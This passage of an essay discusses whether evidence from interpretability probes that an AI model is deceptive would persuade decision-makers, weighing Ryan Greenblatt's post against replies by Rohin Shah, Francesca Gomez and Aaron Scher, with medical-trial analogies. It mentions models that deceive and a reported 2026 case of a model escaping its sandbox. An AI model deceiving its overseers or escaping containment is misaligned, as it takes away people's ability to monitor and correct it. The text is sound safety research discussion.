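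Researchers therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as how often a model misbehaves in tests. A substitute can improve without the real outcome improving, as in the British ovarian cancer trial. But researchers can still run trials on smaller harms. For example, a company could randomly assign its agents' tasks to run with or without a probe, and count how often someone later had to undo damage. Such a trial would show whether the probe prevented any of these smaller harms, but not whether it could prevent a catastrophe.

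### Will evidence from inside a model persuade anyone?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on the risks of misaligned AI, doubts that decision-makers would respond strongly if a probe indicated that a model was deceptive but nobody had caught it doing anything wrong. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, he imagines a tool that accurately shows what an AI expects to happen. The tool indicates that one of the AI's proposed actions will have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. People examine the action, hear an explanation and still can't see the problem. Greenblatt thinks they wouldn't take expensive measures based on the tool's output alone, even with good evidence that the tool works. He expects the same response to suspicious probe readings.

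Amodei, by contrast, argues in his essay that it is hard to rally support for dealing with deceptive AI partly because researchers can't catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. If he is right, seeing those thoughts clearly might persuade people whom theoretical arguments have not.

The best reply to Greenblatt's post (2025) came from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in the comments. Shah doubts that many people plan to rely on internal evidence alone. If a good probe raises an alarm, researchers can investigate further, and will either find behaviour that anyone can recognise as deceptive or learn that the alarm was false. Doctors likewise treat a positive screening test as a reason for further tests. Greenblatt had already listed prompting such investigations among the good uses of interpretability, so the two disagree mainly about how often people forget to investigate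 further.

Francesca Gomez, also replying to the post, pointed out that doctors sometimes act on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, when the patient shows no outward signs, because certain patterns have proved to be early warnings. People might come to trust a probe in the same way if its alarms had regularly preceded misbehaviour that they could understand. This is plausible, but the trust has to come from a long record of outcomes, which barely exists for spontaneous deception.

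Aaron Scher thought Greenblatt was probably right but wanted more argument, and suggested looking at how people had responded to other dangers, such as CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments acted on instrument readings of ozone loss that nobody could see. This seems to count against Greenblatt, but the instruments measured the damage itself, while a probe detects only a possible sign of future damage.

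OpenAI's decisions in 2026 fit Greenblatt's view better. It slowed training after one model escaped its sandbox and another came close to a threshold for dangerous abilities, and it reportedly withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. These cases show that a model's behaviour can lead a company to act even before the public is harmed. They don't show that internal evidence would have failed to do so, because OpenAI didn't have to decide on internal evidence alone.

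Shah's reply leaves one difficult case, in which a probe raises an alarm and further investigation finds nothing. The alarm may be false, or the problem may be found only later, as some cancers were in the Galleri trial. Shutting down a valuable model on such evidence would be hard to justify to anyone who doubted the probe. Less drastic precautions, such as limiting the model's access and having people check more of its work, need much less certainty, and Greenblatt expects that employees who believe the evidence could take some of them without convincing everyone else. He also suggests that a detector could trigger commitments made beforehand, perhaps in a legally binding contract between people who disagree about the danger. They would have to agree in advance on how many false alarms they would accept.
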